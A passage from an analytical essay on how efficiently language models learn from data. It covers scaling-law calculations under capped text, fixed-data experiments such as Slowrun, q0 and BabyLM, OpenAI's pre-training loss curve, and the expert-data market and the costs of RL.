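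E + B/D^β

When data is capped, additional compute becomes less valuable well before the loss reaches the minimum that the data allows. Suppose a developer starts at the compute-optimal point, calculated with the corrected constants. If it can keep adding text, each tenfold increase in compute removes 34 percent of the remaining reducible loss, which is the loss above E. If it can't, the first tenfold increase removes 28 percent, the second 18 percent, the third 10 percent and the fourth 5 percent. At today's prices, the third and fourth increases would cost a great deal of money for very little improvement.

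The height of the floor is uncertain because B and β are hard to estimate separately. For a stock of 100 trillion tokens, the floor is 0.049 above E with the original constants and 0.016 above E with the corrected ones.

Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed that a model trains on its text only once. A developer with capped data would make several passes over it, and would probably have another model paraphrase it too. Qin and colleagues extended the formula to cover this by counting each repeated or paraphrased token as some fraction of a fresh one. They find that the total value of the extra tokens levels off as the developer adds more. With unlimited compute, a stock of D tokens is worth D(1 + R) fresh tokens, where R depends on the size of the model and the amount of fresh text.

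For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, their fit gives an R of about 4 for repetition. Repeating the text can thus make it worth at most five times as much, which roughly halves the data term. R is smaller for larger models. Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters gives only about 0.6, but the largest model in their experiments had only 600 million. Heavy regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text, and averaging the predictions of several models can lower the floor further.

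A more data-efficient training method would lower it too. If the method makes every token worth m of today's tokens, the floor becomes:

E + B/(mD)^β

With the original constants, a tenfold multiplier nearly halves the data term, and a 200,000-fold multiplier shrinks it about 30-fold, provided β stays the same. The second result is sensitive to the fit. The corrected constants give an 87-fold reduction, while in the two full fits by Videau and colleagues, the part of the floor that depends on data shrinks only 7- to 11-fold.

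The developer could use such a method to reach today's performance with 1/200,000 of the text. If each token took as much compute as it does now, training would also need only 1/200,000 of the compute. That assumption may well be wrong, because a method that learns more from each token may need much more compute per token.

The developer could instead keep training on all the text and aim for better performance. Compute would then become much more valuable, because most of the reducible loss would come from the model's limited size and no longer from the shortage of data. With the original constants, restoring the balance after a 30-fold reduction in the data term would take about 23,000 times as many parameters. Training that model on the same text would take about 23,000 times as much compute, which is more than six years of growth at the recent fivefold annual rate.

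A large gain in data efficiency could sharply reduce what a developer wants to spend on compute if it is satisfied with the performance it already has, or sharply increase it if the developer wants better performance. AI companies have shown few signs of being satisfied.

### Three possible learning curves

These calculations kept β fixed, but nothing known about people justifies this assumption. Human performance gives only one point on a learning curve (adult competence after about 200 million tokens of language). It doesn't give the slope, which determines how much a learner gains from more data.

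Placing that point on the Chinchilla curve requires an assumption. People are worse than fairly old language models at predicting the next token, so adult competence doesn't correspond to any particular loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a learner with human-level data efficiency gets the same data term from 200 million tokens as today's methods get from 40 trillion. With the original Chinchilla constants, that term is 0.064.

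At least three kinds of learner would fit this one point. One has a constant multiplier, so each token is always worth 200,000 tokens to today's models. Another has a larger exponent, with B unchanged and β raised from 0.28 to about 0.46. A third learns quickly at first but levels off, with a data term that never falls below 0.05. The table gives the data term for each after training on three amounts of text.

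| Learner | 200 million tokens | 20 billion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods | 1.95 | 0.54 | 0.049 |
| Constant multiplier | 0.064 | 0.018 | 0.0016 |
| Steeper exponent | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.00015 |
| Levels off early | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.050 |

The three efficient learners are indistinguishable after 200 million tokens. The data limit eventually returns only for the learner with a constant multiplier, because more text always helps by the same proportion as it does now.

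With a steeper exponent, the advantage over today's methods grows with the amount of data, from 200,000-fold at 200 million tokens to almost a billion-fold at 100 trillion. Developers would have a stronger incentive than they do now to collect more text and to build models large enough to benefit from it.

The size of the data stock stops mattering for the learner that levels off. Today's methods would catch up with that learner at around 100 trillion tokens.

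Of these, the steeper exponent is most closely tied to theory. Hoffmann and colleagues note that for training methods of this kind, the data term is expected to fall no faster than 1/√D, which corresponds to a β of 1/2. They found 0.28 and urged researchers to look for methods with higher exponents. If B stayed the same, a β of 1/2 would bring the data term down to 0.064 after about 40 million tokens. But B would probably change too. When Besiroglu and colleagues corrected β from 0.28 to 0.37, their estimate of B rose fivefold, which cancels much of the benefit at small amounts of data.

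A comparison at a single amount of data can't distinguish a constant multiplier from a steeper exponent. Researchers with a new method would have to train it on several amounts of text and measure the slope, and even then they could not safely extend the line very far. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When extended to 300 times the largest amount of compute in each set, these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in how much compute they predicted for reaching the same loss. Poor optimisation in the standard procedure caused part of this spread, but in a test on artificial data, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

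A levelling-off is even harder to predict. When Videau and colleagues switched to their own formula on one set of runs, the estimate of E fell from 0.45 to 0.03, although both formulas fitted the runs closely. None of those runs was large enough to show where the loss stops falling.

These difficulties arise even for methods that researchers have run hundreds of times, and there are no runs to fit for an algorithm that nobody has invented. The Chinchilla constants describe one family of neural networks, trained in one way on particular collections of text, and may not hold if any of these changes. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

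Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve altogether. This seems right insofar as the calculation gives good reason to think that enlarging today's models won't close the gap. But the different curve could come from inherited knowledge or a richer stream of experience rather than a better learning algorithm, because the formula describes networks that start from random parameters and learn from text alone.

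## Experiments that train on a fixed amount of text

Scaling-law calculations describe today's standard training methods. Since 2025, several groups have instead fixed the amount of text and looked for methods that learn more from it, however much compute that takes. They used 100 to 200 million tokens, which is close to the amount of language a person takes in while growing up. Their best methods match standard training on roughly five to thirteen times as much text, though the figure depends heavily on what they count as standard training.

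### Getting more out of 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the lowest loss they could reach by training on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. They began by making more passes over the data and training a larger model, as developers already do when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) had found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, and that repetition adds little after about 40 passes.

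Both measures eventually hurt performance. After enough passes over the text, a 300-million-parameter model got worse at predicting new text, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The likely cause is overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training text that don't recur elsewhere. The lowest loss from this standard recipe was 3.75.

The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. Patterns that recur throughout the text keep pushing their parameters back up, while the memory of a single passage gets little support and fades. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models here was 3.2, about 30 times as strong. With that change, larger models were always better, and the loss followed this formula, with N in billions of parameters:

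L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of that limit.

Training an ensemble of several models and averaging their predictions worked better than enlarging one model. The models learn from the same text and differ only in their random starting values and the order of the text. Three models with 300 million parameters each already scored below 3.43, and an unlimited number would reach 3.34. Kim and colleagues explain this with an earlier theory. A passage often contains several clues that are each enough to predict what follows, and a single network tends to learn only one. Networks with different starting values learn different clues, so their average uses more of them. Consistent with this theory, ensembles did best when each member was somewhat overfitted. Retuning the members that way lowered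 the limit to 3.27, and also making them infinitely large would lower it to 3.17.

To express differences in loss as amounts of data, Kim and colleagues also ran the standard recipe on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. By their fitted curve, that recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17, a figure that relies on two infinite limits. It would need 3.75 times as much text to match the best ensemble they actually trained, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and 2.09 times as much to match the best single model with strong weight decay.

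An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, avoids most of that compute. The researchers had an ensemble of eight small models generate text, then trained a new model, the same size as each member, on a mixture of this and the original text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained directly, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's benefit at an eighth of its size. The generated text contains no new facts, but it supplies many plausible continuations where the original shows only one. Text generated by a single model also helped, lowering its successor's loss to about 3.43.

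The largest data saving was in mathematics. Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already pre-trained, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. They report this as a 17.5-fold saving.

Some of that saving comes from an unequal comparison. The 73-billion-token run used settings from an earlier paper, and training on 4 billion tokens with those settings gave only 30.6 percent. Adjusting the parameters after smaller batches and making several passes over the text raised a single model to 35.8 percent, before any averaging. The same tuning might well have improved the larger run too.

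### Slowrun and q0

Slowrun is a public competition that the research company Q Labs started in February 2026. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss wins. The "unlimited" track limits compute to 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, about 100,000 times the compute a small model uses in one pass over the text.

This table lists the main records on that track. The data savings come from finding each loss on the reference curve described below. The compute figures are based on Q Labs' statement that the single pass takes 30 seconds on an eight-chip machine.

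| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Data saved | Compute, relative to one pass by a small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One 2.7-billion-parameter model, strong weight decay | 3.402 | 3.9-fold | 94 times |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 | 5.2-fold | 800 times |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before | 3.126 | 8.0-fold | 1,900 times |
| 19 March | Larger models, more repeated layers | 3.045 | 10.1-fold | 11,000 times |
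| 23 April | More models, further tuning | 3.001 | 12.1-fold | 33,000 times |

The March entry repeats some of its layers, which makes the model deeper without adding parameters. According to Q Labs, each token goes through ten of the middle layers five times before reaching the last few.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed to build an ensemble. It collects many models from a few long training runs, whereas ordinary ensembles train every member from scratch. During each run, q0 varies the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The rate starts high, falls over two passes through the text and then jumps back up, and q0 saves a copy of the model at each low point. The high rate moves the model away from its previous solution, and the falling rate lets it settle into a different one.

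After eight of these cycles, each new copy also learns from the predictions of the copy before it. For example, the text might show only that the next word was "sofa", but the earlier copy's probabilities show that "couch" was nearly as likely. Later copies are therefore better than earlier ones. Without this step, the method lost more than half of its advantage over an ordinary ensemble.

Finally, q0 sets each copy's weight in the average using about 132,000 tokens that none of the copies trained on. Some copies that score poorly alone get a large weight because they are right where the others are wrong.

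q0 reached a loss of 3.003 with 256 passes in total. Eight independently trained models with the same number of passes reached 3.048, which q0 matched after only 56. A larger version made 960 passes, saved 480 copies and reached 2.987, which Mandal and colleagues count as a 12.9-fold saving.

The 12.9-fold figure is measured against nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models. For each of eleven amounts of text between 100 million and 2 billion tokens, the researchers took the lowest loss among three sizes of nanochat model. The curve through these losses reaches 2.987 at about 1.29 billion tokens, which is 12.9 times 100 million.

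This reference makes savings look larger at the low end. Nanochat's loss on 100 million tokens is 4.73, while the larger model used for q0 gets 3.80 from one ordinary pass over that amount of text, already a 2.3-fold saving. Four ordinary passes lower the loss to 3.365, a 4.0-fold saving, and any developer short of text would take these steps. If the same steps would also have quadrupled the value of the larger datasets, q0's own contribution is a little over threefold, close to what Kim and colleagues measured against a standard recipe that already included repetition. The choice of reference also changes the saving for the first Slowrun baseline, which Q Labs originally announced as 2.4-fold but which is 3.9-fold on the nanochat curve.

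### Repeating, masking and paraphrasing

Two groups fitted new scaling laws to training of this kind in 2026. Qin and colleagues, whose law covers both repeated and paraphrased text, found no single rule for how many passes to make. An older law, which has the same ceiling on repetition for every model, fitted their runs about 40 percent worse. They extrapolate that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models or datasets need fewer passes.

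Another language model wrote the paraphrases by putting each document into a different form, such as a table or a list of questions and answers. Training on paraphrases worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, but worse for models above 190 million. The fitted law suggests that paraphrasing stops helping from about 7 billion parameters. Paraphrasing is also a looser test of data efficiency, because the model that wrote the paraphrases had been trained on other text.

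Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random input tokens while training a model to predict the next token. A model that can't rely on the exact wording has to learn more general patterns. At 200 to 400 million tokens, adding masking to strong weight decay had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much text. Each training step needs an extra run through the model, which roughly doubles compute.

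The idea came from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens and had beaten ordinary models when text was scarce. Xu and colleagues reproduced that result with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from poorly tuned ordinary models.

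Like the runs that Videau and colleagues analysed, these did not fit the Chinchilla formula, because extra text helped large models more than small ones. Xu and colleagues propose this formula instead, where U is the number of distinct tokens:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how sharply the limit on performance shifts from the number of parameters to the amount of text. When fitted to runs on 100 to 300 million tokens, the formula predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula.

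### Writing new documents from old ones

Documents in a collection are often related, as a novel is to its screenplay or a research paper to the code that implements it. Standard training treats each document separately. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to have a model learn from these relationships too. They searched the collection for pairs of similar documents and trained a model to write one member of each pair when given the other. They then used that model to write many new documents, each based on a real one, and trained on the real and new text together. They used no outside model, so everything the final model knew came from the original collection.

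Yang and colleagues ran much larger tests than Slowrun. In one, a model with 3 billion parameters had 10 billion distinct tokens and trained on 200 billion in total. In another, it had 50 billion and trained on a trillion. They compared it with a model that made 20 passes over the same text and one that had far more distinct text. All three processed the same number of tokens, but this comparison leaves out the compute used to write the new documents.

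The new documents helped at both sizes. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same method, reports up to 60 percent of the gain that 20 times as much distinct text would have given. If every doubling of the text helped equally, that would match the gain from about six times as much text. Later doublings usually help less, so the true multiple is probably smaller.

### Training on artificial patterns first

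A more radical idea is to train a model on artificial patterns before it sees any language, in the hope that it learns general skills such as tracking which items belong together. Computers can generate unlimited amounts of these patterns. One kind consists of brackets of many types, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket later. Another comes from cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Earlier studies had reported that training on automata patterns lowered perplexity, a measure that rises exponentially with the loss, by up to 8.6 percent.

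In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested these claims again in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*. With the original settings, they got a 5.4 percent improvement from the automata. They then changed only the size of some of the random numbers a model starts with. That improved the model trained without artificial patterns by 9 percent, and the difference between the two methods disappeared.

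At equal compute, training on artificial patterns never beat training on ordinary text, even when the text was the same 100 million tokens repeated. Adding the patterns on top of the normal training did help with 50 or 100 million tokens of language, but the benefit was gone at a billion. Stern and colleagues also found that models began to forget the patterns as soon as training on language started. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but did not clearly improve the models' language.

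### Training on a child's worth of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, bases its word limits on how much language children hear. For the 2026 round, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) invited models trained on under 10 million or under 100 million words, and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the rules allow ten passes over the text, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that they don't limit compute.

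The models learn grammar much better than they learn facts about the world. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the organisers' baseline trained on 100 million words picks the grammatical sentence of a pair 74.7 percent of the time, and a model that learns how to split up words as it trains does so 78.2 percent of the time. On EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gives 50 percent, the two models score 54.4 and 55.4 percent. The model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) had the highest EWoK score in the 100-million-word track when the paper came out, 59.5 percent. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar score in any language of the multilingual track in early May was 80.75 percent, in English.

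People who have heard that many words know far more about the world than the models do, but they didn't learn it all from language, so the challenge can't show how much of the difference comes from the learning method. Some entrants try to supply a little of what text lacks. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overall winner of a separate Chinese competition also trained its model to predict how words are pronounced.

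### Tenfold savings and a 200,000-fold gap

The savings in this table have different references, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Data saved | Compute | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1-fold, 2.3-fold in the limit | Several passes by a model with 1.4 billion parameters | 1.6 billion tokens |
| Ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75-fold, 5.2-fold in the limit | Five such models, about 16 passes each | 1.6 billion tokens |
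| Ensembles for mathematics (Kim and colleagues) | 17.5-fold, partly from better tuning | Eight models with 3 billion parameters, several passes each | 4 billion tokens |
| q0 (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9-fold, about 3-fold beyond four ordinary passes | 960 passes | 100 million tokens |
| Repetition (Qin and colleagues) | Up to 5-fold with 600 million parameters, less for larger models | Many passes | 30 billion tokens |
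| Masking (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3-fold | About double | 400 million tokens |
| Documents written from related ones (Yang and colleagues) | Up to 60 percent of the gain from 20 times more text | Same training, plus writing the documents | 50 billion tokens |
| Artificial patterns (Stern and colleagues) | None by a billion tokens | An extra stage of training | 50 billion tokens |
| BabyLM, 2026 round | Not measured as a saving | Ten passes, otherwise unlimited | 100 million words |

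To close a 200,000-fold gap, Slowrun's 100 million tokens would have to be worth 20 trillion. So far they are worth about 1.3 billion, which is about a fifth of the way on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, even with the generous reference.

Multiplying the rows together would exaggerate the progress. Weight decay, masking, ensembles and distillation all reduce overfitting to some extent, so each helps less when combined with the others. Returns to compute are also falling. Slowrun's saving rose from 3.9-fold to 12.1-fold in eight weeks, while its compute rose about 350-fold. The last step, from 10.1-fold to 12.1-fold, tripled the compute.

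These results are much weaker evidence about learning methods that nobody has tried. Q Labs chose a small amount of text partly to make it practical to test radically different algorithms, but the winning entries are still familiar kinds of networks, with better tuning and a lot of averaging.

### Whether the savings would hold at trillions of tokens

Kim and colleagues found a saving of at least fivefold at all four amounts of text they tested. The curves for their three recipes fall at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, and level off at almost the same loss, between 1.89 and 1.96. If both were exactly equal across the recipes, the saving would be the same for any amount of text.

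That is reasonable evidence for a few billion tokens, but a frontier training set of 40 trillion is 25,000 times larger than their largest test. Xu and colleagues used text from the same web collection, and their curve for infinitely large models has an exponent of 0.125 and levels off at a loss of 0.31. Extended to 40 trillion tokens, it predicts a loss of about 0.9, whereas none of the curves from Kim and colleagues can fall below 1.89. Differences in set-up might explain a little of this gap, but hardly a factor of two. Both fits closely match the runs they are based on, but at least one must be badly wrong at 40 trillion tokens.

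There is also good reason to expect smaller savings in large runs. Slowrun's models have about 18 parameters per token of text, so they overfit severely, and preventing this helps them a lot. Llama 3 70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, so it had much less opportunity to memorise its text.

The law from Qin and colleagues implies that unlimited repetition could add the equivalent of about 30 further copies of the text for a model and dataset like Slowrun's, but only a seventh of a copy for a model with a trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens. The second figure is a very long extrapolation, and the law doesn't cover ensembles or distillation. Similarly, artificial patterns gave a real benefit at 100 million tokens, but it had disappeared by a billion.

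The best opposing evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, whose method still helped with 50 billion distinct tokens. If compute keeps growing and the supply of text does not, frontier models will also have more parameters per token, and these techniques would then help them more.

### From lower loss to better skills

Most of these studies select their methods by loss, but a lower loss is useful only if it brings better skills. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, test scores did improve as loss fell, and runs with repeated text followed the same curve as runs with paraphrases. Kim and colleagues chose their methods before looking at any test, and their best ensemble then scored 9 percent better on three standard tests than their best model without strong weight decay.

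For q0, the saving is 16-fold measured by average test accuracy and 12.9-fold measured by loss. The difference may not mean much, because the reference curve is so flat in this region that one percentage point of accuracy either way would change the 16-fold figure to 13-fold or 19-fold.

Other results are more mixed. The largest model from Xu and colleagues scored 10 points higher with masking on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but its score without masking was 45 percent, which is worse than guessing. Most of the other changes were small. Stern and colleagues found that artificial patterns improved some narrow grammatical skills and harmed others, with no consistent gain overall.

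The models' skills are still modest. After 960 passes over half a person's lifetime intake of language, the q0 ensemble answered 49 percent of the questions on ARC-Easy, a test of easy school science where guessing gives 25 percent. None of these tests measures how much data a trained model needs to learn one more skill, though the mathematics experiment comes closest. In that experiment, an ensemble of eight models used 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, 20 times all the language a person takes in by adulthood, to raise the score on school-level word problems from 28 to 53 percent.

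## What the record of frontier models shows about data

Experiments with 100 million tokens show how much less text developers could use if it were scarce, but frontier models were built while text was plentiful. The public record suggests that most of their progress came from more compute and from more and better data, and much less from learning more per token. The record has large gaps because the leading companies rarely publish how big their models are or how much text they trained on.

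### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured separately how much progress came from training recipes and how much came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published training recipe and a public text collection. They then trained small models on combinations of recipes and text from different years, which let them change one while keeping the other the same.

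The recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, differ in the network's design, its initial parameters and the algorithm that updates them. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

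A model best predicts text that resembles its training text, so comparing models by loss would have been unfair. Patel and Han instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in text raised scores by the same amount as using 12.0 times more compute, and six years of improvements in recipes by the same amount as using 3.7 times more. The two gains hardly depended on each other, and adding separate effects for text and recipe accounts for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

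If the gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That rate is within the range of 1.3 to 6 that Villalobos and colleagues cite for algorithmic progress in general. Better text accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

Only the gain from recipes is an improvement in the learner. The 12-fold gain comes from changing the training data, and a model trained with the 2019 recipe gets most of it too. The quantity of data contributed little to this gain. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough.

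The 3.7-fold gain is also a saving in compute, and the saving in text may be smaller. If a developer keeps parameters and data in balance, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so the new recipes would need only about 1.9 times less text. If the model stayed the same size, they would need 3.7 times less. At those rates, closing a 200,000-fold gap would take 55 to 110 years. This is a poor forecast, since developers had little reason to use less text while they had plenty, but it shows how little of the gap ordinary improvements have closed.

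### How far the result extends to large models

Training Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han expect both numbers to be different at that scale.

They think that better recipes mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much research has gone into preventing these problems. Tests on small models show almost none of the benefit of this work. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the same problem with a made-up example in which a technique reduces the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

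Better text may matter less for large models than for small ones. Developers have to choose a small model's text carefully because it can store so little, but a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Heavy filtering also shrinks the collection, which would force a developer to train on what remains dozens of times. Both effects reduce the share of progress that comes from better text, though nobody outside the companies that build these models knows by how much.

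The tests may also favour the newer text. If the makers of a collection select pages that raise scores on school-style questions, models trained on that collection will score higher on OLMES without improving as much at everything else. Patel and Han also left out machine-written text, which the companies use widely, and every stage after pre-training.

### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures for much larger models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pre-training but has had no fine-tuning or RL. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt loss as a common measure of progress and use it in shared safety standards.

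OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it keeps out of training. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI was already judging GPT-4.5 this way because questions from public tests often end up in training sets.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.156 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by 17 percent. According to these lines, the loss fell more between February and November 2026 than it had in the previous three years.

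Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The main exception in this flat period was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, whose loss was similar to GPT-5.5's in 2026. So part of the later improvement may come from a return to larger base models.

### Competing explanations for the faster fall

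The most ordinary explanation, which fits the timing well, is that delayed improvements arrived together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also takes it as widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training during those two years, which would have left it with a backlog of research and a lot of unused room to increase compute. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks any alternative has to improve on it.

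AI systems may also have sped up the research. A METR investigation of Anthropic, discussed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), found that capabilities there improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The investigators thought AI automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued. However, their main reasons for thinking so are redacted, and they studied a different company with a different measure. Gradual automation should bend a curve smoothly rather than break it sharply, but 13 points are too few to tell which happened.

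Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so GPT-4o's loss would look too high and the flat period could look flatter than it was. But the tokenizer change was in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

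Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and found that the three losses were strongly correlated. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI may have changed its mix of training text more than the developers of these models did.

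### What a single loss curve cannot separate

Even if the loss fell seven times as fast, the curve can't show that models became more data-efficient. With a multiplier m for the value of each token relative to today's tokens, the data term in the Chinchilla formula becomes B/(mD)^β, where D is the number of tokens. Because m and D appear only as a product, training on ten times as much text lowers the predicted loss as much as a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Better text also lowers the loss, as does a larger model, up to a point.

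Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. That would show how much of the fall came from using more compute, but it would not separate the effect of more parameters from that of more tokens, or the effect of better methods from that of better text. Separating these would require OpenAI to publish the sizes of its models and training sets, and to run old and new methods on the same text, as Patel and Han did on a small scale.

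The curve also leaves out everything after pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan stresses that loss does not depend on RL, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

RL can have a large effect on capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Frontier models gain about 16.6 points a year on the index, so the 22-point difference is worth more than a year of progress.

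Ivanov estimated that about half (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent) of the progress of the best open models released between January 2025 and July 2026 came from something other than lower loss. Scores on the index rose 6.9 points a year among models with equal loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models.

The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. The break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader indexes of capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, a benefit that loss doesn't measure.

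### The market for expert data

Progress after pre-training depends partly on data that companies buy. Besides demonstrations and grading rules, suppliers sell RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. According to Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor bought Deeptune in 2026, after Deeptune had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. SemiAnalysis explains that copying websites and applications takes a lot of slow, routine programming, so AI companies outsource much of it.

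Mercor's sales show how fast the business is growing. They came to $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91 percent of that came from AI developers, and roughly two thirds went to the specialists who did the work. By June, Mercor was selling at a rate of $2 billion a year. Foody, its chief executive, says its network has more than five million experts. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

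Nobody has good figures for the whole industry. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data business, cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that put the industry at over $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies. If the other suppliers grew as fast as Mercor, the total for 2026 would be around $17 billion.

This is a lot of money for data, but it is small beside spending on chips. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* argues that human data costs more than training compute. Both can be true, because the final training runs, which produce the released models, use only a small part of a company's compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute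 spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs.

Patel treats this market as evidence that models learn new skills inefficiently. The spending shows that more expert data makes models better, but it is weaker evidence about the minimum data a model needs, because a company that sells the same skill to millions of customers will pay a great deal to raise the model's success rate from 90 to 95 percent. Foody argues that professional work depends both on how people generally do a task and on how a particular company does it, and that no model starts with this knowledge. Mercor profits if he is right, but the claim is plausible, so some of the spending may reflect missing knowledge more than inefficient learning.

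### Why RL needs so many attempts

RL uses up practice tasks quickly because each attempt teaches the model very little. Pre-training gives the model the correct answer at every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens before getting a single score. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information on average, and only 0.08 bits if the model passes 1 percent of the time. The score also doesn't show which step went wrong, whereas a student can find the mistake by reading a worked solution.

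GRPO, a common RL method, compares many attempts at the same task and adjusts the model toward those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and there is nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time needs about 460 attempts for a 99 percent chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 46,000. Much of the value of expert demonstrations is that they raise the success rate before RL begins.

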